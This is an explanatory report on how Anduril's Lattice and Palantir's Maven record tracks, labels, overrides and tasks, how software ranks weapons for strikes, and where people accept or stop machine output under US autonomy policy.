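| Tracking data | A quality score from 0 to 15, a count of sensor hits, the time of the last measurement | Quality 9, 14 hits, 14:02:10 |
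| Relationship | The equipment and sensors tracking the object | Tower 3, camera and radar |
| Disposition | One of six labels | Unknown |
| Platform type | A text description | "VEHICLE" |
| Target priority | Whether it is, for example, a threat or a high-value target | Not set |
| Provenance | Integration name, data type, source identifier, source time | "tower-feed", "camera-radar", "T3-0412", 14:02:10 |

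The uncertainty fields can hold the covariance that tracking software calculates when it combines readings. A publisher that has no data on how errors in different directions are related may fill in only the variances for east, north and up. If the access road runs north-east, the truck's uncertainty would then appear as about 15 m both east and north. Other software could not determine from these values that most of the uncertainty lies along the road.

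The quality score is harder to interpret because Anduril defines it only as a number from 0 to 15, with no formula. A 9 from one manufacturer's radar may not mean the same as a 9 from another's. The tracking data can also include an estimated number of objects, because one entity may represent a group. A single symbol on the map could represent four or five vehicles travelling together.

Lattice's disposition field has a sixth label, "assumed friendly". The field cannot store a probability, so a track that software rates as 55% likely to be hostile and one that it rates as 95% likely could carry the same label. "Unknown" is also the field's default value, so the record may look the same whether nobody has assessed the truck or an analyst has studied it and could not classify it.

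The platform type determines which icon the operator sees, and disposition sets the icon's colour and frame. Lattice draws a specific icon only if the platform type matches an entry on a published list exactly, apart from capitalisation. The list includes "CAR", "POSSIBLE CAR" and "AGNOSTIC GUN TRUCK", but not "ambulance". If a classifier recognised an ambulance and published that word as the platform type, the word would remain in the record, but the map would show only a generic icon for a land object.

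Provenance names one primary source, but the relationship component can add more detail for a track built from several sensors. Anduril's *Add entity relationships* describes a relationship as a link from one entity to another, such as from a track to the asset that detected it. The link lists each sensor actively tracking the object, the time of its last detection and its working condition. One possible condition is "degraded", which Anduril illustrates with a sensor that is off calibration. This could alert an operator or investigator to a misaligned camera if someone had noticed the fault and the publisher had filled in the field.

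A track's position can be stored in either of two components. The current reference recommends a newer one called "kinematics" for tracks and warns developers not to fill in the older location component as well, because the values could conflict. Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, the published code for a Rust toolkit, has no kinematics component, and the sample track in Anduril's *Publish entities* still uses the location component. Two feeds connected to the same system may therefore record position differently, and a search of only one component could miss some tracks.

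### Updating and deleting a track

Only the source that published an entity can edit or delete it directly. As the truck moves, the tower sends new versions of the record, and Lattice accepts each one only if its source time is later than that of the version it already holds. This stops a delayed message from moving the truck back to an old position. Anduril's *Publish entity* sets out both rules.

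It also makes the picture depend on the source's clock. If the tower's clock were two minutes fast and then corrected itself, its next reports would be timestamped earlier than the one Lattice already holds, so Lattice would reject them for two minutes. During that time, the map could show the truck where it was before the correction.

A track lasts until its publisher marks it no longer live or its expiry time passes. The expiry time must be less than 30 days ahead, but the publisher can set it much sooner. Anduril's sample record for an aircraft expires after one minute, and the accompanying code sets the expiry time five minutes after each update. If the tower lost sight of the truck behind a building and stopped publishing, the track could soon disappear from the map.

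### Linking two tracks

At 14:02:30, a patrol vehicle's radar also publishes a track on the access road. Software at the base correlates the two tracks, treating both as the same truck. One track becomes the *primary*, which represents the whole set, and the other becomes a *secondary*. Both entities still exist under their own identifiers, so a user can later separate them. Anduril's 2025 reference does not explain how software chooses the primary, or whether it recalculates the primary's position from the secondary's readings. The reference also allows for sets with no primary.

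Each link records who or what made it, whether it was manual or automated, and whether it is local or global. A local link stays on the node where it was made, while a global link goes to the other nodes. A *node* is one installation of Lattice with its own copy of the picture. Links have no field for how close the match was, such as the distance score that tracking software uses to compare tracks.

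The label "automated" covers very different kinds of software. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* says that developers can build separate services that modify Lattice data, such as track correlation and "generative AI synthesis of track pictures". An investigator would have to look up the integration named in a link's provenance to find out what kind of software made the link.

When links conflict, a manual link outranks an automated one if both are local or both are global. But a local link always outranks a global one, whoever made it. On any node, the order from strongest to weakest is therefore:

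1. a local link made by a person
2. a local link made by software
3. a global link made by a person
4. a global link made by software

The same ranking applies when a user separates tracks, which Anduril calls decorrelation. Suppose that at 14:04 an analyst at the base realises from the video that the patrol's radar had picked up a different vehicle, a farmer's truck. She separates the tracks and shares the change globally. This prevents software at the base from linking them globally again, since it could otherwise repeat the mistake every few seconds. However, if software on the patrol's node has linked the tracks locally, that link outranks her change, and the patrol still sees one truck.

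Anduril does not explain why local links take precedence. One possible reason is that people and software near a sensor can have better or more recent information than a distant headquarters, especially when communications are poor. In this example, though, the person who checked the video is on another node. How often this could happen depends on whether deployed correlation software makes local or global links, and that information is not in the public documentation.

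### How nodes come to hold different pictures

A sensor or program publishes an entity to its local node, and Lattice passes it to other nodes over a network called Lattice Mesh. Anduril calls this approach "local-first". A patrol that loses its radio link can keep using the data on its own node, but it won't receive an analyst's correction.

The older version of Anduril's *Entities overview* describes the shared picture as eventually consistent, which means that nodes may disagree for a time but their copies converge as updates reach them. The page gives no time limit for convergence, which it describes as subject to operator controls. Administrators can also use most of the components in the record to filter which entities go to which nodes. If an administrator withheld a sensitive feed from an allied unit, for example, that unit's picture would continue to differ from the administrator's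 however good the connection was.

Global links can cause another lasting difference between nodes. An entity can belong to only one correlation, so if two nodes make conflicting global links, the most recent one normally applies. But the node that made a global link also stores it locally, so other nodes' links can't override it there. Suppose the base links the truck to one track at 14:06, and another headquarters links it to a different track at 14:07. Most nodes would adopt the headquarters' link, but the base would keep its own. Under these rules, the conflict would last until someone changed one of the links.

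To reconstruct what an operator saw at a given moment, a reviewer would therefore need to know which node the operator was using and what data had reached it by then.

### Changing a track's label

Users who did not publish a track can still change some of its fields through an override. Anduril's *Override entity components* gives the example of a surveillance tower that publishes a track as unknown. An operator following standard procedures then decides that the track is suspect and changes its disposition. In the invented example, an operator makes this change at 14:05:00, after the truck stops beside the airbase's fence.

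Lattice records the operator's change as an override and leaves the tower's data unchanged. The override record holds a request identifier, the name of the field and the new value, here "suspicious". Lattice sends the override to the other nodes, and each node reapplies it whenever the tower publishes an update. Operators therefore see "suspicious" even if the tower continues to report "unknown" every second.

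The override prevents the next routine update from erasing the operator's judgement, but it can also hide better information. If the tower's camera got a clear view of the truck a minute later and its software changed the disposition to "neutral", the operators would still see "suspicious" until someone cleared the override or set a new one. The Docs.rs reference for the Rust toolkit includes a separate command for clearing an override.

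Anduril marks each field that users may override. In the 2025 reference, these include a track's disposition, nationality, name, platform type and expiry time, but not its position.

Anduril's *OverrideEntity* extends this power to any authorised user or service, so software can also override a label. Whoever does so asserts that they are "certain of the change". Certainty is a high standard for a label like "suspicious", which people use because they are unsure. The override record does not show whether the operator watched the truck for ten minutes or glanced at it once.

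If several users or services change the same field at about the same time, Lattice keeps the last change. Unlike the rules for correlation, the documented rule for these conflicts doesn't give people priority over software. Suppose an analyst changes the truck to "neutral" at 14:05:02 because he recognises it as a contractor's, and an automated threat-assessment service changes it to "hostile" at 14:05:03. Once the updates have spread, every node would show "hostile". Anduril doesn't specify whose clock determines which change came last.

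Lattice keeps only the latest override provenance for each field in this component, and does not distribute the full history. The truck's record would therefore list the threat-assessment service as the source of "hostile", but would no longer show that two people had chosen other labels seconds earlier. When a user makes the override, the provenance can include their email address. But provenance is optional in the Rust toolkit's requests, and the toolkit's reference does not specify whether the server adds the user's identity when it is omitted.

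### From a track to a task

At 14:06:00, an operator sends a drone to look more closely at the truck. Lattice stores this instruction as a *task*, which can go to a vehicle, a program, a person or a group. Anduril's public examples of tasks include visually identifying an object and investigating it. The *Tasks overview* tells developers to ask Anduril for the list of task types they need, so the public examples do not show whether or how Lattice represents a strike as a task.

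Anduril's detailed 2025 reference, *Task*, describes a record that identifies a task's creator as a user, a system or a team. The record can also show on whose behalf the creator acted, so if planning software created the drone's task for the operator, it could name both. The creator field never changes. Other fields identify the assignee, any larger task it belongs to, and whoever last updated the task. None of the main fields is reserved for the person who approved the task, although developers might record the approver in the task's detailed specification.

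Each task has two version numbers. One increases when someone changes the instruction, for example by giving the drone a new search area, and the other increases when the task's status changes. Anduril's *Get task* describes an option to retrieve a particular version, so earlier instructions may still be available. In the current reference, one node owns each task, so changes happen there in a single sequence. According to the toolkit's reference, Lattice also ignores a status update if its version number is lower than the latest one it has. Tasks are therefore less exposed than overrides to conflicts between nodes.

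A task's status shows how far it has got. The 2025 reference distinguishes between sending a task, receiving a response from some system at the other end, and receiving an acknowledgement from the system that will carry it out, which could show whether an order had reached the drone. Once a task has ended, as either successful or unsuccessful, nobody can update it. Error codes distinguish cancellation, rejection by the assignee, a timeout and a failed attempt. Operators can ask to cancel a task that Lattice has already sent, but Anduril lets the assignee accept or reject the request, depending on how far the task has got.

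A task can also include copies of the entities it concerns. Lattice does not update these copies while the assignee carries out the task. If the analyst persuaded his colleagues at 14:06:20 that the truck belonged to a contractor, and they changed its label to "neutral", the copy in the drone's task would still have the label "hostile". Software that needs current information has to request it separately. The outdated copy could be valuable to a reviewer, though, because it may preserve a label and position that have since disappeared from the live record.

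### What remains after a track expires

The older *Entities overview* states that Entity Manager, the service that maintains the shared picture, "doesn't provide historical data". It supplies the current state and reports changes as they happen. When the truck's track expires, Lattice deletes the entity and reports the deletion. Anduril tells developers to then remove the entity from their software's memory or display. According to the current *Entities overview*, Lattice also does not restore an entity after a restart if nobody has republished it in the previous five minutes.

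An investigator who searched Entity Manager for the truck the next day would therefore probably find nothing, but records might exist elsewhere. The toolkit lets connected programs receive a continuous stream of entity changes, and a program could save each change with its time. Such a recording could show the truck's label changing from "unknown" to "suspicious", "neutral" and "hostile". It would cover only the components the program had requested and the updates that had reached its node.

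Interface documentation shows what developers can send and request, but not what a deployed system logs elsewhere. Anduril or the Army may keep server logs, screen recordings or full override histories that outside developers never see. Some tasks are marked as managed by another system, which may hold part of the evidence. Before judging whether the records are enough for a review, an investigator would have to ask the unit what it was recording at 14:05 and on which nodes.

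## How a track becomes a recommended strike

Anduril's public documentation covers tracks and tasks but does not explain how software proposes a weapon for a target. Video demonstrations of the Maven Smart System show this step, and CSIS supplements them with interviews from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The demonstrations show how the maker and the buyer intend people to use the system, but a unit under pressure may use it differently.

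### From a box on the screen to an order

Image-recognition models search satellite imagery and live drone video, and Maven displays each potential target inside a yellow box. Software searches first because there is far too much imagery for people to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from its satellites. But analysts then mostly look where a model has already found something. If the model boxes a rocket launcher but misses the school bus beside it, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for the bus.

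An analyst then confirms or corrects the label, and a confirmed detection can become an entry in a list of targets. The detection identifies an object, such as a truck carrying a rocket launcher, but listing the truck as a target implies that attacking it is lawful and worth a weapon. Whether it is depends on who is using the truck, who lives next to it and what the commander wants to achieve. A model trained to recognise trucks in pictures has no information about these things.

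Once the user selects a target, Maven shows the aircraft and other weapons nearby and compares them by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same kinds of sensor feed that found the target, though a camera that shows a collapsed building often can't show who was inside.

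Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, he says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Moving everything into one interface removes delays and copying errors. It may also remove some accidental checks, because each time staff moved a detection by hand, they had a chance to notice that it looked wrong.

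### How software ranks weapons

CSIS names some of the factors in the comparison but not the formula that combines them. A common method is a weighted sum. The software converts each factor into a score between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds up the results:

S = w₁T + w₂D + w₃F

T, D and F are the scores for time, distance and spare fuel. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one.

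Suppose three aircraft could attack a rocket launcher parked in a village. The time score falls from 1 for an immediate strike to 0 for a wait of 20 minutes, and the distance score falls from 1 at the target to 0 at 100 km. The fuel score rises from 0 for an aircraft that would have to leave at once to 1 for one that could stay for 200 minutes. The weights for time, distance and fuel are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 in the speed-first score, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the fuel-first score.

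| Aircraft | Time to strike (score) | Distance (score) | Spare fuel (score) | Speed-first total | Fuel-first total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 4 min (0.8) | 60 km (0.4) | 20 min (0.1) | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Helicopter | 8 min (0.6) | 30 km (0.7) | 60 min (0.3) | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Armed drone | 12 min (0.4) | 40 km (0.6) | 180 min (0.9) | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The jet ranks first when the weights favor speed and last when they favor fuel, although the aircraft and the target are the same. The choice of aircraft could matter a great deal to people in the village, because the drone could circle for three hours and wait for a street to empty, while the jet has 20 minutes. A staff officer might give time a high weight because launchers tend to move, but would then be making the same trade-off for every target on the list without having looked at this village.

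The ranking also depends on how each factor is scaled. Suppose someone decides to give full marks for 60 minutes or more of spare fuel. With the speed-first weights unchanged, the jet now scores 0.67, the drone 0.54 and the helicopter 0.69, so the helicopter comes first. A filter can have an even larger effect because it removes an option before scoring starts. A rule that excluded aircraft with less than 30 minutes of spare fuel would remove the jet, and the operator might never learn that it was available.

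Whoever sets the weights, scales, filters and detection thresholds therefore makes part of the decision before any operator sees the target. That person could be a commander, a member of the unit's staff or an engineer at Palantir. CSIS does not identify who chooses the settings for Maven or say whether operators can see them. An investigator who interviewed only the operator could miss the person whose choice put the jet at the top.

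Human planners have preferences too, and rarely write them down. A weight of 0.7 in a settings file is easier to find and correct than an officer's habit of always calling for jets, if someone kept a copy of the settings used that day. Operators can also disagree with the ranking. The demonstrations show users comparing aircraft by time, distance and fuel, so an experienced operator could use those figures to choose the drone despite the ranking.

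The real algorithm may consider other factors, such as the size of the warhead. If its score has no term for expected civilian harm, a large bomb and a small missile that could arrive at the same time would rank equally, and someone would have to notice the difference at another step. The software also ranks the options without checking whether the target was identified correctly. If an analyst had mistaken a farmer's truck for a launcher, the software would still find a suitable aircraft to attack it.

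### Data that sensors do not refresh

A radar may update a vehicle's position every second, but it can't show what a building is used for. For that, people and software rely on reference data, including databases of known sites, maps of where civilians live, and no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Analysts compile this data and have to revise it when conditions change.

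A strike can destroy a clinic even when all the software works as designed. Suppose that in 2017 an analyst enters a walled compound in a target database as an ammunition depot. The soldiers leave in 2021, and a clinic moves in a year later. Nobody revises the entry or adds the clinic to the no-strike list. In 2026 an image model correctly detects a large building and two trucks inside the wall, and software correctly matches their coordinates to the database entry. A search of the no-strike list correctly returns no result. The ranking algorithm proposes a suitable aircraft, and its bomb lands within a metre of the aim point, destroying the clinic.

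More accurate sensors would not have prevented this, because better coordinates would only have made the bomb more likely to hit the building. A recent image might have helped if someone had studied it for signs of a clinic, such as patients queuing at the gate. But an analyst who believes the site is a depot may check only that the building is still standing.

Even slow change makes a database unreliable if nobody reviews it. If 2% of sites change use each year, about 10% of the entries will be out of date after five years, or roughly 960 in a database of 10,000. Not all of these sites will have become civilian, and analysts probably review important targets more often than the rest. Still, a force that suddenly needs a thousand targets may have to use entries it had little reason to review in peacetime.

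Checking targets against a no-strike list may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose that 10% of the entries in a target database describe sites that have since become civilian, and that the no-strike list omits 10% of all protected sites. If the errors are unrelated, only 1% of the entries are civilian sites that are also missing from the no-strike list. If the same office maintains both and never learned that the sites had changed, the figure could be close to 10%. This is like counting one camera report twice, because the two sources seem independent but lack the same information.

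Software could display the date each entry was last reviewed, or block a target whose entry is too old. CSIS mentions neither feature in its account of Maven. People who built the system recognise the general problem. The U.S. Army War College (2026) highlighted a remark that AI depends on "the governance on that data" in its introduction to a podcast with Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel and one of Maven's main architects. In the clinic's case, that governance failed years before the strike, perhaps in an office the operator had never dealt with.

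### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English and work through far more text than they could read themselves. According to Terrill, officials say the system processes about six million pages a day. Reading that much at one page a minute would take 12,500 people an eight-hour shift.

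Palantir connects these models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three of the tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio offers assistants with access to an organisation's data and software. Maven Logic lets people build and release functions that use a language model without writing code. A member of the unit, rather than a professional programmer, might therefore build a function that sorts reports about possible targets.

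Language models can also propose what to do. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and uses the same screen to advance the plan. The video illustrated planned features, so it is not evidence that any unit worked this way. In March 2026 Palantir described a more specific arrangement, in which drone detections enter Maven and an assistant suggests next steps. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

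Accounts differ on how far this goes in practice. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, cites people familiar with the technology who said the data was fed into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, denied that AI picks targets and described targeting as a process. Both accounts could be true if a model suggests candidates and people choose among them, but the model would still strongly influence which targets people consider.

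A source who had seen a Palantir demonstration told the BBC that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A brief is useful because it leaves things out, but the omissions can matter. If an officer asked about the compound in the example, a model's answer might identify it as an ammunition depot but omit that the information dated from 2017. The answer might also cite three reports without indicating that all of them relied on one satellite image. Language models also sometimes produce claims that none of their sources support. A commander who read only the brief could not detect any of these problems.

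According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir says it has added AI agents, which are language models that can use other software, to check a step in the targeting process that Palantir does not manage. Clubic does not identify the step or report how many errors the agents catch. An agent could flag a depot that now appears to be a clinic if it compared the database entry with recent reports, but it would repeat the error if it consulted only the old database.

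### Which models Maven uses now

Until 2026, Maven's language features ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 the Pentagon sought contract terms that would allow any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for ending use of Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

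By October 2026, both the Pentagon and Palantir said they had replaced Claude. Sankar said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with "open-weight" models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own computers. His list covers the department as a whole. The clearest evidence about Maven comes from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he gave no test results. Google's Gemini is available on GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform, but that alone does not show that Maven uses it.

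The date of the change is less certain. Michael said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for military operations against Iran. Some of that use may have been outside Maven, since Michael had said the wider transition was 90% complete. But the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, and a former defence official told the BBC that such models are hard to remove.

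The legal dispute over Anthropic's two supply chain risk designations continues. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court ruled in August that one was unlawful and retaliated against the company for its public statements. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported on 25 September that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

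The appeals court reasoned in part that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. Other suppliers train and update their models too. Sankar also said that people who build AI applications choose which models to use, so two teams could get different summaries of the same reports on the same day. An investigator looking into a strike from the summer of 2026 could not assume which company's model, or which version of it, had written the brief.

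### How fast and how large

US Central Command had 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The total does not show how many sources rely on the same sensors or databases and could therefore repeat the same error.

The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps' cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The older cell handled urgent targets and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The assessment that CSIS quotes does not define "performance", so the smaller cell may have matched the older one's output but not its error rate. Exercises are well suited to measuring accuracy because the organisers know what each object is.

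In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Officials put the total for the first 96 hours at more than 2,000. If both figures are roughly exact, the pace fell to about 330 a day after the first day. One likely reason is that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. If so, the first-day total is a poor measure of how quickly Maven can get from detecting a new object to a strike, and much of the accuracy depended on work that analysts had done before the war.

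Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. Assuming ten working days of eight hours, the labour per strike would fall from four hours to about 14 seconds. Nobody could assess a target properly in that time, so the claim makes sense only if other people have already checked the targets and the planner is mainly assigning aircraft and weapons. Sankar has a commercial interest in the figure, and Stan reports no measurements to support it.

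An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. It is unclear which tasks the official meant or whether the two gains multiply. There is even less evidence for artillery. The division commander's assessment of NGC2 after the July exercise, that it worked but was not yet optimised, included no firing time or error rate.

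Faster data gathering could improve accuracy. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, analysts could spend that time checking each target. Commanders could also cut staff or strike more targets.

The error rate matters more as the number of strikes rises. If 1% of identifications are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. To keep the number of mistakes constant, the larger force would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%. CSIS gives none of the figures needed to test whether Maven has achieved anything like this: counts of the labels that analysts rejected, the target entries that proved out of date, and the strikes that hit something other than what the operator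 believed was there.

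## Where a person accepts, changes or stops the machine's output

A machine's output becomes a human act when a person who could reject it confirms it, changes it or lets it stand. In a planned strike this can happen at seven points. The armed services restrict their detailed targeting manuals, and units divide the work differently, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Decision | Who usually acts | What they see | What they could check independently | What later steps take for granted |
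|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a detection | Image analyst | A box around an object, with a label | The full image, older images, another sensor | The object is what the label says |
| Changing a disposition | Operator or analyst, sometimes software | A track and its current label | Live video, flight plans, a call to nearby units | Someone had a good reason for "hostile" |
| Nominating a target | Targeting officer | A confirmed object and a database entry | The entry's age, recent reports on who uses the site | The site has a military use today |
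| Reviewing law and expected civilian harm | Legal adviser, collateral damage analyst | The target file, the proposed weapon, a map of nearby buildings | No-strike lists, recent video of people in the area | The estimate fits the weapon and the time of day |
| Approving the attack | Commander with engagement authority | A summary and the reviewers' conclusions | The underlying file, by questioning the staff | The reviews still hold |
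| Releasing the weapon | Pilot, gunner or drone operator | An order, with coordinates or a sensor view | Whatever the weapon's own sensor shows | The order was valid |
| Aborting | Anyone in the chain who sees a problem and can reach the weapon's operator | Live video, radio reports | Late changes on the ground | If nobody calls an abort, nobody saw a problem |

### What each person takes on trust

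Each person reviewing a proposed strike judges one part of the case and mostly accepts the rest. A legal adviser can decide whether an ammunition depot would be a lawful target, but usually can't tell from an image whether the suspected building is a depot. The analyst who estimates civilian harm usually relies on the same identification of the building, so both can do their jobs well and still fail to stop a strike on a depot that has become a clinic.

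Extra reviewers help only if they draw on different information. If four reviewers each independently caught half of the wrong identifications, about 6% would get past all four. If all four relied only on the same outdated entry, almost every error in that entry would get through.

The facts behind an approval can also change after it is given. Suppose that at 15:00 a commander approves a strike with a small missile from a drone, based on an estimate that it will hurt nobody outside the building. At 15:20 the drone has to leave, and the software ranks a jet with a much larger bomb first. The target is the same, but the estimate no longer applies, and someone has to notice this and send the case back.

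Agreeing with the machine's output tends to leave less evidence than disagreeing with it. In Lattice, changing a track from "hostile" to "neutral" creates an override, but if an operator studies the track for ten minutes and agrees with "hostile", its record looks as if nobody had opened it.

Aborting the strike is the only safeguard if the scene changes in the last minute, and it is often too late to abort. A bomb dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall, and the pilot generally can't divert one that steers to fixed coordinates. If a family walks into view during those seconds, the people watching the video can do nothing. Even before release, an observer who sees the family needs a working link to the pilot to stop the strike.

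### How much time a planned strike gets

People can review a planned strike over hours or days, and can return to it when new information arrives. High strike totals make such long reviews harder to believe. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have 86 seconds per target, and ten teams splitting them would have 14.4 minutes per target. Ten is only an illustration, because the real number of teams isn't public.

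Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a target. Suppose analysts had prepared 800 of the targets in the preceding weeks, and the ten teams divided these up and spent five minutes checking each one for changes. That would use 67 of the day's 240 team-hours and leave 52 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. The average would still be 14.4 minutes, although no target received that amount of time, and it would exclude the analysts' earlier work.

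Averages can also overstate how much time reviewers had for each strike. If half of the 1,000 strikes took place in the first three hours, each of the ten teams would have had 3.6 minutes per strike. Planners might have examined those targets thoroughly the week before, but that earlier review would not have shown who was in the building on the morning of the strike.

If a proper review of each target takes a team two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 team-hours. That would take about 83 teams working around the clock for one day, or ten teams for a little over eight days. Careful review of a thousand targets is therefore feasible if it starts early enough, but much less feasible for targets that appear after the war begins. To find out whether a target received a careful or a hurried review, someone would need the times at which each reviewer opened and approved its file.

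### Deciding before the drone arrives

People have far less time to decide in drone defence. Suppose a radar detects a drone 3 km from an airfield, approaching at 30 metres per second, and the defenders want to stop it at least 500 m away. The drone will cover the 2.5 km to that point in 83 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the drone, a person has 33 seconds to decide. If ten drones arrive together and one operator handles them in turn, the operator has about three seconds for each.

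No lawyer can review an attack in three seconds, but the commander can make most of the decisions beforehand by setting the conditions under which the system may fire. For one night at this airfield, the order might allow the system to attack any object that enters a marked zone, moves like a small drone and sends no friendly identification signal. That order replaces the separate nomination, review and approval of each target. Software confirms the detection, sets the disposition and releases the weapon, and the operator can only stop the process.

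The commander has made a real decision that required judgement, but it covers a whole category of objects and comes hours before anyone knows what will fly over the fence. A teenager's camera drone that drifts over that night would meet every condition. A lawyer could have raised this risk in the afternoon, and the commander could have narrowed the zone or added a minimum speed, but each added condition also gives an attacker something to exploit.

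A commander can also delegate only some decisions to fire. For example, the commander might require the operator to click before the system fires on a single drone, and allow automatic fire only when more than three arrive at once. The operator would then have time to look closely at the camera drone. Even during a mass attack, the operator might be able to divert a slow interceptor in flight, though not a burst from a gun.

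### What the operator did at Yuma

Before the Army chose Lattice for IBCS-M, its counter-drone command programme, a seven-day trial took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Public accounts do not establish what the operator did in the four successful intercepts.

*Anduril’s Lattice chosen as US Army’s counter‑UAS fire control platform* (Singsit, 2025) lists the features that Lattice demonstrated, including "autonomy-enhanced fire control", tracking distributed across several sensors, and the optimisation of engagement sequences. The last probably means that software chose or proposed the order in which to attack the drones. *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) describes the winning product as software that "manages engagements", which is no clearer about who set their order.

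The trade site NextGenDefense claims that Lattice integrated a new sensor and weapon to "autonomously detect, track, and intercept" drones. The part of Anduril's release that DefenseScoop (2025) quoted makes a weaker claim and mentions a single operator managing several threats. "Autonomously" may be NextGenDefense's own paraphrase.

At least three arrangements fit these accounts. The operator may have picked each drone and ordered each shot while the software aimed, may have accepted targets and weapons that the software proposed, or may have switched on an automatic mode and watched. Any of these could produce four hits from four attempts. Under US policy, the automatic mode would make the system an autonomous weapon, while the other two would make it semi-autonomous.

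The U.S. Marine Corps gives a clearer account of a different test at Yuma, on 10 March 2026, of a system for defending fixed sites. The system paired Lattice with Anvil, a four-rotor drone that Anduril builds to intercept other drones. Anvil tracks its target autonomously but intercepts it "with human operator command", which the operator gives once the track carries a hostile designation. In this account, the Marine Corps does not say who or what assigns that designation. Because Lattice lets authorised software change a disposition, a person could order an intercept based on a hostile designation that no person had checked.

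The Marines' procedure doesn't settle what happened in the Army's trial, since the same software can run in different modes.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on human judgement in the use of force is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's list of directives, still showed the 2023 version on 13 August. A newer version may have replaced it since, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

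The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds more like a prediction than an obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide. One argument for the looser standard is that requiring separate approval for every shot would make the ten-drone attack very hard to stop.

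The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | Counter-drone example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The operator picks each drone, and software tracks it, aims and times the shot | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, while an operator can intervene | Software fires at drones in a zone, and the operator can stop it | Not required for certain kinds of local defence against objects |
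| Autonomous without supervision | Software | An interceptor patrols and attacks drones with nobody able to intervene | Required, except for weapons such as some jammers that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

Senior review requires three top officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before units receive it. In urgent cases, one of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement.

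Under the directive, an operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Choosing a general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as selection. A commander who authorises fire at any small drone over the base tonight has therefore not selected a target. If software then picks the drones, it is operating as part of an autonomous weapon, even though a person set every condition.

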